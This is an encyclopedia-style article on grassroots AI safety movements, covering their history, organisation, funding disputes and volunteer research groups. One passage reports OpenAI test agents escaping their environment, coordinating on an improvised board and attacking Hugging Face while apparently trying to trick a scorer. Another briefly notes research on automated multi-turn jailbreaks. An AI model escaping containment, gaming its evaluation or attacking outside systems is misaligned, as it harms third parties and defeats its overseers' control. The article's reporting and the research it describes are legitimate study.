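# Decentralised AI alignment and governance movements

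## What these movements are and how they arose

Decentralised AI alignment and governance movements are the volunteer groups, open research collectives, small campaign bodies and loose coalitions that try to make artificial intelligence safer independently of any large laboratory, university, foundation or government. Some do technical research in their spare time. Others march, lobby lawmakers or collect signatures. They began on internet forums in the 2000s, and by the end of 2026 they were running street campaigns in several countries. They are still small. The London march of February 2026, which Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called the biggest AI protest in Britain up to then, drew about 300 people at its peak.

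Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People also use the word more loosely, and Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, complain that this leaves unclear whose wishes a system should follow. AI governance means the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that determine how people may build and use AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable models.

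### What makes a movement decentralised

In a decentralised movement, unlike an ordinary organisation, no single body can command the participants, anyone or almost anyone can join, and money and decisions come from several places. Four common kinds of group meet these three criteria to varying degrees.

| Kind of group | Can one body command participants? | Is entry open? | Do money and decisions come from several places? |
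|---|---|---|---|
| Open online forum | No, though moderators can remove posts and people | Yes, usually with a free account | Decisions do; hosting often depends on one owner |
| Federation of chapters | In part, through a shared name and rules | Yes, for those who accept its aims | In part, and it varies by chapter |
| Coalition for an event | No, any member can walk away | By agreement among the organisers | Yes, each member brings its own |
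| Small nonprofit | Yes, a director and a board | No, it hires | Rarely, since one board decides and a few donors pay |

Event coalitions are the most fully decentralised, but they may last only an afternoon. Longer-lasting groups are less loosely organised. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful models, is a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to an October 2026 Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Pull the plug*. Its national chapters have their own directors, but PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Its US branch accepts people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, as its organising director explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Pull the Plug, a British direct-action group with about 300 members, relies on an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry,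 so its funding is not very decentralised, however easy the group is to join.

A small nonprofit usually fails all three tests by itself, but it can still belong to a decentralised movement if nobody can give orders to both it and the movement's other groups. The term "decentralised" therefore suits a network better than any one group within it, and most networks are decentralised only to a degree.

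Two other bodies of writing use similar words for different things. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) apply "decentralised AI" to projects that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Members vote on which AI projects to fund and who may use the results, though the paper acknowledges that one person with many accounts could capture such a vote. For Peter and Devlin, decentralising alignment means adapting a language model to the particular community that will use it, with that community taking part, because developers now tune models to the preferences of a narrow and mostly Western group. Neither idea needs volunteers, chapters or campaigns, and a company could adopt either.

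### From forums to street protest

The earliest meeting places were mailing lists and blogs. LessWrong, a discussion site started by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, gave people without academic posts a place to argue about how a very capable machine might go wrong. In 2018 AI Safety Camp began putting volunteers into small teams for research projects lasting a few months. EleutherAI followed in 2020 as a chat server. Its members set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, and publicly debated whether this was safe, as Clifton and colleagues note.

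Public campaigning came later. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The same month, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Stop AI formed in 2024 to demand a permanent ban, and was willing to break the law nonviolently.

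In June 2025, a researcher from Social Change Lab, which studies protest, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that AI had produced scattered acts of resistance but no movement. Coalitions marched the following year in London in February and in San Francisco on 11 July. About 400 people joined the San Francisco march, with worries ranging from rents and job cuts to extinction, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). In October, protesters across the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

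In July 2026, the same month as the San Francisco march, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test consisted of cybersecurity problems, some of them perhaps impossible to solve. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In the two organisations' interpretation, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and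 disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

Social Change Lab had listed grievances, leaders, resources, political openings and a "trigger event" as the five things a movement needs, and had noted that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements. PauseAI's growth fits that description fairly well. After the breach, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits these figures to the Guardian. These figures suggest that the resignation brought in far more volunteers than the breach did, but the breach had been in the news for weeks by then, so the two effects are hard to separate.

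The marches had started to grow earlier. The San Francisco crowd marched on 11 July, at the height of the attack and five days before Hugging Face disclosed it. When PauseAI UK marched again in London on 21 November, Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gave the turnout only as "hundreds", so it is unclear how many of the autumn's new volunteers went on to march.

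### The inside game and the outside game

Campaigners distinguish between an inside game, which seeks change through jobs and private access, and an outside game, which uses public pressure. For most of its history, AI safety advocacy relied on the inside game. Supporters took safety jobs at frontier developers, went into government or wrote for think tanks.

Transformer credits that approach with several results: the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023; the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading laboratories to test models; and the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU has delayed parts of its Act. Inside the companies, safety researchers have won computing time for alignment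 work, but critics suspect that their presence also helps firms look responsible while they keep building more powerful models at full speed, a practice the critics call "safetywashing".

An official who adopts a policy on private advice can drop it when the advisers lose their access. One argument for the outside game is that public support might make the policy politically harder to drop. Another is the scale of the industry's political spending. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of American political funds, launched with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. A few hundred well-placed experts cannot match that through access alone.

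Decentralised groups work both inside institutions and through public pressure from outside. EleutherAI and the forums trained people who could later take jobs inside institutions. PauseAI holds marches, but its volunteers also arrange private meetings with members of the European Parliament, as *One year of PauseAI UK* describes.

### Extinction risk and present harms

Campaigners also disagree about what the main danger is. Safety campaigners worry most about future systems that escape human control and might cause human extinction, while ethics campaigners focus on the harm AI companies already do to workers, artists, minorities and the public. This dispute began before 2023, but the pause letter made it public.

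The letter called for a public, verifiable pause covering all key actors, and said governments should impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, including those of Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but no major developer paused.

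The first work the letter cited as evidence of risk was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The researchers who wrote it replied within days in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They accused the letter of fearmongering and of exaggerating what the technology could do. They said it ignored the exploitation of workers and mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products put out. They accepted some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make decisions about AI. They objected most to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which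 they thought drew attention away from the people who build and sell the systems.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace much of the dispute to a disagreement about how likely it is that people will be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. The safety side thinks they eventually will, while the ethics side thinks the chance in the foreseeable future is close to zero. People who hold the second view will see money spent on the problem as money taken from real victims, and may start to doubt the good faith of those who spend it. The safety side also prioritises the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics side prioritises those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

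Even so, Bristow and colleagues find considerable common ground. Both sides think technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, worry about competitive pressure, and support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two camps are stereotypes, and that in practice they overlap and have internal disagreements. Because the paper maps arguments rather than counting campaigners, it cannot show how many fit either description.

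In February 2026, PauseAI UK organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, which concentrates on existing harms, and other grassroots groups. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers demanded that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Speakers and marchers gave very different reasons for attending, including extinction, corporate power, data centres' water use, and the scraping of illustrators' work. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that "we do not agree on everything" but that everyone had arrived at "slow down".

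A shared demand was enough for a march, but it did not merge the camps. Anews names only PauseAI UK as organiser of the November march, and the protesters quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* spoke mainly about extinction and loss of control.

### The case for and against dispersal

The first argument for keeping such a movement dispersed is that people who aren't paid by a frontier developer can criticise it without risking their salaries. This independence is partial, because the Guardian found that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns that resist rapid AI development. Dispersal also gives the movement local reach, since lawmakers have reason to listen to their own constituents and a volunteer chapter can bring constituents to them.

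Decentralisation may also help a movement survive a crisis in one of its groups. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI had its own leaders and rule against illegal acts, and three months later it was co-organising the London march.

The same episode also supports the other side, because outsiders may not know or care which group is which, and nobody in the movement had the authority to restrain people who acted in its name. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, opposes building a mass movement. He argues that it exposes serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters", and he expects a broad coalition to push unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, similarly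 fears that passionate newcomers with a poor grasp of the subject would swamp the people who understand it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that specialists underrate the public's ability to follow complex topics. Neither side has much evidence yet from AI itself.

Duplication is easier to see, since by 2026 someone worried about AI could join PauseAI, Stop AI, Pull the Plug or Stop the AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco march. Each group needs its own organisers, funders and press contacts, and the same people might well attend events held by several of them.

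The groups also have different demands, which makes bargaining difficult. Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major laboratory to commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and Stop AI wants a ban. If a frontier developer accepted the conditional pause, Stop the AI Race could declare victory, but the others would have good reason to carry on. A trade union can offer an employer an end to a strike because its members will usually return to work after a settlement, whereas no one can make that kind of offer for these groups. Financial Express reported that the companies had not directly answered the demand for a conditional pause, so this made little difference in July 2026. It would matter once a company wanted to negotiate.

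## How the groups are organised and paid for

A company that wanted to settle with these groups would first have to find out who can speak for each one. That depends on who sets the group's positions, who may use its name and who can expel people. The table compares a federation, a coalition formed for a single action, and a volunteer hub with almost no staff.

| Structure | Who decides? | Who may use the name? | Who can expel? |
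|---|---|---|---|
| Federation (PauseAI) | A paid central team sets the shared positions, and chapters run their own work | Chapters that hold a licence from the centre | The centre can revoke a chapter's licence, and chapter leaders can remove members |
| Coalition for one action (the London march of February 2026) | The organising groups, by agreement beforehand | Each group keeps its own name | Nobody, though a group can refuse to work with another again |
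| Volunteer hub (Alignment Ecosystem Development) | Two paid staff for the main website, and a volunteer contact for each other project | Each project has its own name | There is hardly any membership to lose |

### A federation, a coalition and a hub

PauseAI started in 2023 as a group chat on Discord and became a formal federation in 2026. A leadership team of about twenty people, whose attendance at meetings varied, ran it until December 2025. A small paid executive team has since taken over. According to PauseAI, this team makes the decisions for PauseAI Global, the coordinating organisation, including setting strategy, allocating money and coordinating the chapters. The chief executive, Maxime Fournes, is responsible for the budget and major outside relationships. An organising director manages the national directors, and a communications director handles messaging and the press. The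 team reports to a board that includes PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can give their views through an advisory council.

Each chapter adopts a mission statement, a set of public positions, messaging guidance and a code of conduct. It can add to these documents but not contradict them, and it decides almost everything else itself. According to PauseAI, national groups typically have their own website, social media accounts and legal entity. They use the name under a licence that the centre can revoke. The centre also wants to own the web domains and social media channels that chapters rely on, so that it can withdraw those too, but it had not finished this work by June 2026. Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national chapter, which refers the important ones to the communications director.

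In Germany, a local group usually starts with one keen volunteer. Someone from the national chapter who works full time on local groups helps plan a first event, travels to the city and hands out flyers with the newcomers. The group then joins a monthly call with other local groups. The national chapter suggests meeting topics and tries to make sure the group would survive if its leader left. Volunteer groups often end because a leader leaves, and some early PauseAI groups ended when one or two people became busy or moved away.

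PauseAI's leaders want this much control over the name and message because fast growth brings in people with other aims. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. His chapter accepts them, but steers its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

Critics also worry that experienced political operators could take over a large crowd that agrees only on stopping AI. For example, AI companies might set up a sham self-regulation body and win it a seat on any panel that decides which research may continue. They could then shut out their competitors while continuing their own research. PauseAI hopes that a single clear demand and well-trained organisers would make this harder. At one meeting of national chapters, a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines, and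 within minutes a representative who had worked on climate change warned that companies could exploit them, giving examples from greenwashing. The warning was useful, but a friendly proposal at an internal meeting is easier to handle than a deliberate takeover attempt.

Ordinary supporters have less influence than chapter leaders. PauseAI asked people to sign a statement calling for a treaty to impose a temporary pause on training the most powerful systems. After more than 700 had signed, PauseAI removed the word "temporary", which some thought implied that the pause would be short, and invited anyone who objected to email to have their name removed. The change was small and PauseAI announced it openly, but it told the signers only after making it.

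The coalition behind the London march in February 2026 needed much less formal structure. The organising groups agreed beforehand to demand a pause, and each recruited marchers under its own name. PauseAI UK estimates that it and Pull the Plug supplied equal numbers. Neither could expel the other. PauseAI can only refuse to work with an unwelcome partner again, and it says it will not ally with groups it expects to foster violence.

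With such a loose arrangement, nobody has the authority to say what an event concluded. The London march ended with a citizens' assembly, and PauseAI later told potential donors that people who had come because of present harms had converged there on the demand for a pause. An attendee who supports PauseAI saw no sign that anyone had changed their mind. In the attendee's account, people sat at tables of about eight and talked about their worries, one person from each table read out a list, and somebody summarised the lists at the end. The attendee was also unhappy that PauseAI's own speaker on the march had not mentioned extinction.

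Alignment Ecosystem Development is a nonprofit and a community of volunteers that supports online projects for people who want to work on AI safety. Its main project is AISafety.com, a directory of resources. According to *About us*, the site runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. The money pays for one full-time salary, one part-time salary, and costs such as hosting. The two paid team members make the project's decisions, and everyone else is a volunteer.

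Volunteers can join a monthly call to choose an existing project or propose their own. *Volunteer projects* lists a named contact and a status for each project, and one was marked "Seeking owner". A hub like this is cheap to run and its members have little to fight over, but nobody can order a volunteer to take over an abandoned project. This hub also depends on one grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and would lose both of the people who make its decisions if the funding stopped.

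StakeOut.AI, another campaign group, proposed a "Safer AI Global Grassroots United Front", in which people around the world would press their governments for AI laws with one voice. The plan does not seem to have produced such a front. By late 2026 the main campaign groups were still marching and lobbying under separate names, with different demands, and PauseAI's leaders had told donors in June that, as far as they knew, no other organisation was building a movement of this kind across continents. A united front needs someone to decide its message, which proved too difficult even for two organisations that shared a name.

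### Jo Freeman's argument and the split at PauseAI

In her early 1970s essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", the American feminist and political scientist Jo Freeman explained how women's liberation groups that tried to do without formal structure ended up with leaders nobody chose. Freeman argued that every group that lasts develops a structure. If a group has no rules for making decisions, a circle of friends who already talk outside meetings will make the decisions, and other members may not know who belongs to the circle. The members never appointed these people, so they have no procedure for removing them. Journalists need someone to quote, so they turn whoever is available into a spokesperson, and the other members may resent this but cannot stop it. Freeman wanted groups to assign specific tasks to named people democratically, hold them to account, rotate the jobs, and share information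 widely.

PauseAI before 2026 looks much like the groups she described. Its direction depended partly on which of about twenty people attended a given meeting, and many of its decisions were made in a sprawling chat server. In the United States, the movement's public face was Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare. The Inside View's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* introduced her as the person running the movement's "US front". According to PauseAI, she registered PauseAI US as a California nonprofit in January 2024, a month after supporters in Britain incorporated PauseAI UK.

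In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore said of the founders of Stop AI, "I kicked them out". The expulsion protected her organisation's rule against illegal protest, but did not stop them from campaigning under another name.

For a while the two PauseAI organisations got on well. One of Global's volunteer team leaders said they worked closely together in different roles, and that the American group had connections in Washington and protested more at the AI companies' offices. Even after Fournes became chief executive, PauseAI listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. By June 2026 Global was describing PauseAI US as a separate organisation with a different leadership and approach. In late summer Fournes emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership".

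Supporters and critics argued about the email at length on LessWrong, in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Global explained that it criticises harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It said that vilifying people it hoped to bring into talks would not win the argument. It also thought the AI safety community was starting to come round to a pause, and wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

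Elmore believes confrontation is necessary. She has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that there is no "right" way to tell this to people who do, because they dislike the criticism itself. According to one participant's summary of her case, polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. She has also said that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US, which made it hard for Global to dismiss them as private opinions. A member of her staff, however, said the organisation's top priority was to get volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

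Some of Elmore's critics want AI safety as much as she does. One man who works in the field said she had compared him to a defender of slavery after he attended a conference where Anthropic employees were present. Another participant replied that she had been reacting to a post of his that seemed to endorse the AI companies and that he later called a joke. Critics also objected to her call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. Her defenders answered that asking for a trial is not a call for violence, since courts exist so that people do not have to resort to it.

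Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, said that in Global's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his organisation's name to do it, though he did not endorse all of Global's reasons. Others thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because campaigners have to judge whether the head of an AI company is likely to keep a promise.

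Freeman's argument explains part of this. Global's volunteers in other countries had not chosen Elmore and could not remove her, yet newcomers assumed that she spoke for them. One person had been nervous about joining PauseAI UK for that reason. Elmore also had few people who could check what she said. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she described herself as "a one woman show on stuff like media communications" after having to correct the description of a protest. A critic wanted the wider community to create "mechanisms" against such unilateral action. Elmore called that silly, saying that she had made a mistake, had tried hard to fix it, and planned to have her first employee review all communications. On Freeman's view this would not be enough, because the employee would answer to Elmore.

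PauseAI US, however, was a registered nonprofit with an executive director, and Elmore had formal authority within it. But it shared a name with Global, and the two organisations had no agreed way to settle a dispute over that name. Global can revoke an ordinary chapter's licence, but in this case it made an announcement instead. Participants in the discussion debated whether Global should rename itself, and one suggested that a donor could offer Elmore a deal to give up the PauseAI name and start a more combative organisation. Neither idea would have been needed if Global could have taken the name back.

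Global's formal structure now lets anyone look up who is responsible for what, but it has done less to bring about the democratic control that Freeman also wanted. The chief executive announced the break by email, and American volunteers then had to work out for themselves where to direct their efforts. Global said it looked forward to building more with people in the United States, but it had no other chapter there for them to join.

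### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, a foundation that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, long supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. It wants other donors to fund the field too. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it offers to draw up lists of recommended grants for new donors, introduce them to experts and find projects to fund jointly. With more donors, a group that one foundation turned down could apply to others, though this will help less if the new donors all take their advice from Coefficient Giving.

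The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, according to Fortune. Elmore has confirmed that it also funds PauseAI US. As a donor to both sides of the split, the institute is better placed than either to insist on a settlement over the name.

Regranting spreads decisions more widely. A donor gives a sum to several people who know the field, and each of them chooses grants without asking the others. Manifund, an online funding platform, has run a programme like this since 2023. People with a small or unusual project then need to convince only one regranter, who may already know them. This reliance on personal contacts is also a weakness, because a volunteer with no friends in the field may never meet a regranter. Another newcomer, grantmaking.ai, has run a $1 million round, which is more than PauseAI raised in its first three years but would give each group little if dozens shared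 it.

Some of the money, including Pull the Plug's, comes from within the industry that the groups want to restrain. People who work on a technology may be the first to worry about it. But if a group's donor is anonymous, as Pull the Plug's is, its members cannot judge for themselves whether the donor wants something in return. A group with a single donor may also have to close if the donor loses interest.

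Campaigners expect much larger sums from employees of the AI companies, especially Anthropic, as they start to give away the money they have made. Groups that attack those companies may not receive much of it, because an Anthropic employee might well hesitate to support an organisation whose director thinks it is wrong to work there. One donor, who was looking for causes that would not soon receive large sums from Anthropic employees, thought that Elmore's views made PauseAI US an especially good candidate.

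### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recruits a panel of recommenders to study applications. They estimate how much good each applicant would do with its first dollar and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. The recommenders discuss their estimates with each other and revise them, while the donors state how much they want to rely on each recommender. Software then simulates the division of the money, always giving the next dollar to the applicant for whom it has the highest stated value. The donors review the result and can adjust the final amounts.

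Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to divide between two applicants, a research group and a campaign group. She values the research group's first dollar at 10. The value of each further dollar falls steadily and reaches zero at $100,000, because by then the group would have all the money it could use. After the group has received *x* thousand dollars, its next dollar is worth 10 − *x*/10. She values the campaign group's first dollar at only 6, but the value of further dollars falls more slowly. After that group has received *y* thousand dollars, its next dollar is worth 6 − *y*/20.

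| Total given so far | Research group | Campaign group | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 5 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 4 |

The research group gets the first $40,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 6, the value of the campaign group's first dollar. After that, the software splits the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both groups. The value of a dollar to the campaign group falls half as fast, so it receives $2 for every $1 that goes to the research group. When the money runs out, the next dollar would be worth 4 at either group, and moving money between them could not raise the total value. If the recommender had given everything to the research group, her favourite, its last dollars would have been worth almost nothing.

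The fund uses several recommenders and designed its process so that an applicant can receive money because one of them is enthusiastic, even if the rest are indifferent. This ought to suit unconventional groups, which tend to divide opinion.

Even so, Elmore reported in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that PauseAI US received nothing in the fund's main round in late 2024. It had earlier received some of the fund's "speculation grants", smaller sums that individual advisers can approve before a main round. Two years later, a participant in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* claimed that the fund had blocked all money for advocacy, along with anything that resembled a call for violence. He said the definition of such a call was broad enough to cover jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The claim comes from someone who disagreed with the policy, and the fund has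 not been quoted confirming it.

If he is right, the exclusion would override the curves. Without the campaign group, the $40,000 it received in the example goes to the research group, where each dollar is worth an average of 2 instead of 5. The total value of the round, measured as dollars in thousands multiplied by their stated value, drops from 620 to 500. A donor could still have a sensible reason for the rule, because the recommender's figures might leave out the damage that a reckless campaign could do to other groups the donor supports. Enough damage could make the campaign group's true value negative.

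### What the campaign groups live on

PauseAI Global and its chapters ran for three years on less than $600,000 in total. Leading the Future, the pro-industry political network, started with more than 160 times as much. In June 2026 PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It said it could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences with $300,000 a year. With about $1 million a year, it would add staff, including a policy director and two regional organisers, and give start-up money to new chapters, particularly in Asia. With $3.5 million, it would hire five regional organisers and run paid publicity campaigns for the first time.

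Soon after the appeal, Fournes reported a donation that would keep Global going for about two more months. If no more money came, he planned to return to a volunteer-run structure. A supporter asked how he was telling chapter organisers, who might be giving up their evenings for a body that would be gone in six months. He replied that the public appeal was part of how he was telling them, and that he was trying not to alarm people more than was warranted.

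PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, including staff. Global had always paid for this, but under the new federation each national chapter is supposed to raise its own money. In the spring of 2026 Global could promise to support the British chapter only until the end of June, and the chapter had no money for the months after that. It still held its November march. Other chapters depended less on Global. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and Global calls it the first chapter to support itself. A director of PauseAI Australia said that his chapter's volunteers would carry on without Global, although they would miss its help.

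The move to separate fundraising weakens Global's control over its chapters. While Global paid a chapter's staff, it could influence the chapter through the budget. A chapter that raises its own money can disagree more freely, and Global can influence it only through the licence and the shared channels. Global has little control over PauseAI US, which has its own money and a name Global cannot take back.

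Small donations have not replaced large ones. When Fournes became chief executive, supporters offered to match €21,000 of donations over Christmas, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. If fully matched, the appeal would have raised €42,000, enough to run Global for roughly two months on its survival budget. PauseAI US asked for $10,000 for software to help volunteers phone their representatives, and at one point had raised $6,375 from nine people. The average of about $700 suggests a few committed supporters more than a broad base of small donors.

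Fundraising also takes up time that organisers could spend on campaigning. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore describes entering an election for a share of a pot of donations. The voters were members of the effective altruism movement, who try to give where their money will do the most good. She spent a lot of time answering demanding questions and did well in the rankings, but received nothing from the pot. Several donors who had read the discussion gave separately. She concluded that trying to persuade effective altruists was no longer worth her time. She predicts that if the movement survives, it will split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry.

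Organisers who want to set up a new fund say that some applicants to the established funds have waited more than five months for an answer promised within four weeks, and that major funds have had no full-time staff dedicated to AI safety. These organisers have an interest in making the existing funds look bad, but a wait that long would be serious for a group like PauseAI UK, which had only a few months of money left in the spring.

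### Is grassroots work underfunded?

Vael Gates, who works on bringing people into AI safety, claimed in November 2026 that grassroots work is badly underfunded. The claim relies on groups' own summaries of their work, and groups that need money have good reason to describe a large need. PauseAI's figures have the same weakness. The federation reported that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer by June 2026 and that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years.

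These figures make it plausible that PauseAI could find work for more organisers. For a donor, though, it is underfunded only if the next dollar would do more good there than in research or expert lobbying, and a long queue of volunteers doesn't show that it would.

Most people who have explained why they decided against giving to PauseAI are individuals on forums who do not speak for large funds. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one user doubts that a pause is good policy, finds some campaigners far too certain of catastrophe, and thinks that protests can make the cause look ridiculous. Others do not want to be associated with Elmore. One of her critics said he would not give Global a dollar while it kept the same name as her organisation and failed to explain how closely the two had been linked. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's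 refusal had made Global afraid of upsetting its big funders, and thought this best explained its odd argument about character and nonviolence. The timing is consistent with his view, since the announcement came within months of an appeal for money, but Global had other reasons to act, including that Elmore's posts were putting off newcomers.

Another potential donor approved of PauseAI's strategy but held back because its federation has no organisation in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to go through if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, and that a group of smaller countries could propose terms without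 either power appearing to give in to the other.

Some donors seem willing to fund advocacy. Fournes says ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers and works to reach the public, has a budget roughly ten times PauseAI's. Donors may find ControlAI easier to assess because it can tell them how many lawmakers it has met. They may also prefer an organisation whose staff they can hold responsible for what it says, which no open movement can fully offer.

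The objections are weaker as a case against grassroots work in general. Elmore's posts are no reason to refuse to fund PauseAI France, which has its own members and leaders. The worry about geography applies to the French chapter but not to PauseAI US, a registered charity since December 2024 whose volunteers visit congressional offices. A donor who rejects PauseAI US because of its leader, and the other groups because they are not American, would have to fund a new group in the United States or accept very little organised public pressure for a pause in the country with the most important AI companies.

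## Coordinating alignment research outside laboratories and universities

Research teams avoid much of the trouble that campaign groups have over names and leaders. A team studying how a language model represents a lie doesn't have to agree with anyone about a treaty. It still needs a question worth answering, members with the right skills and someone who will notice when the work is wrong. AI Safety Camp, EleutherAI, Apart Research and SPAR each approach these needs differently.

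### AI Safety Camp

At AI Safety Camp, project leads choose the questions. For the January to April 2026 edition, the organisers asked prospective leads for a proposal by late September, promised each of them at least one call with an organiser, and gave them three weeks to improve the plan. The organisers then asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could finish it in three months, and whether the lead would see it through. They reject any project they expect to advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. Leads of research projects needed some experience, such as a year of a PhD.

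At AI Safety Camp, newcomers applied to the accepted projects, and each project's lead picked a team. The teams met weekly for fourteen weeks. Leads had to give at least ten hours a week, and the camp had no money for stipends. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, reports in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the previous year's edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects.

AI Safety Camp checks projects mostly before they start. It says that for one edition, a single organiser gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19. After that, a project's quality depends largely on its lead. Chris Leong, a former participant who returned to lead a project, thought the camp left too much to the judgment of people new to the field and should filter projects more. Linda Linsefors, another organiser, replied that every project already needed a sensible account of how it would help. In its appeal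 for the twelfth edition, the camp nevertheless promised to examine each project's research assumptions more rigorously.

AI Safety Camp's 2025 teams did very different kinds of work, according to the camp's list of their outputs. One team found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers, while one of Google's Gemma models does not. Another automated "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, and found that attacks spread over several messages work better than those in a single message. A third team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

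Some projects stalled. One team was studying the errors of a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. The team got stuck training the next tool it needed, and a second set of experiments was inconclusive. A project with 23 members ended with preliminary results that it still had to validate.

Camp projects risk folding at the end of April, when the weekly meetings stop and few teams find money to continue. Ellen reports that projects from the first nine editions went on to receive $1.4 million in grants. About two-thirds of that went to two projects, one of which Ellen leads. The camp's own funding is also precarious. The organisers had to ask for two more weeks of fundraising to avoid cancelling the tenth edition. For the eleventh, they raised about $45,000 of the $300,000 they wanted, enough for some 25 projects but no stipends.

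### EleutherAI

EleutherAI's members meet on a public chat server, and the group has no application round. In its early years, a project began when somebody proposed it and enough people with the right skills joined. Nobody assigned the work, and people could leave whenever they liked.

Members of EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text for training language models, then trained and released their own models, including GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. In 2023 they released Pythia, a family of models with public training data and many versions saved during training, so that researchers can see when a behaviour first appears. Outsiders can download such work and run it again, which is a stronger check than a promise of internal review.

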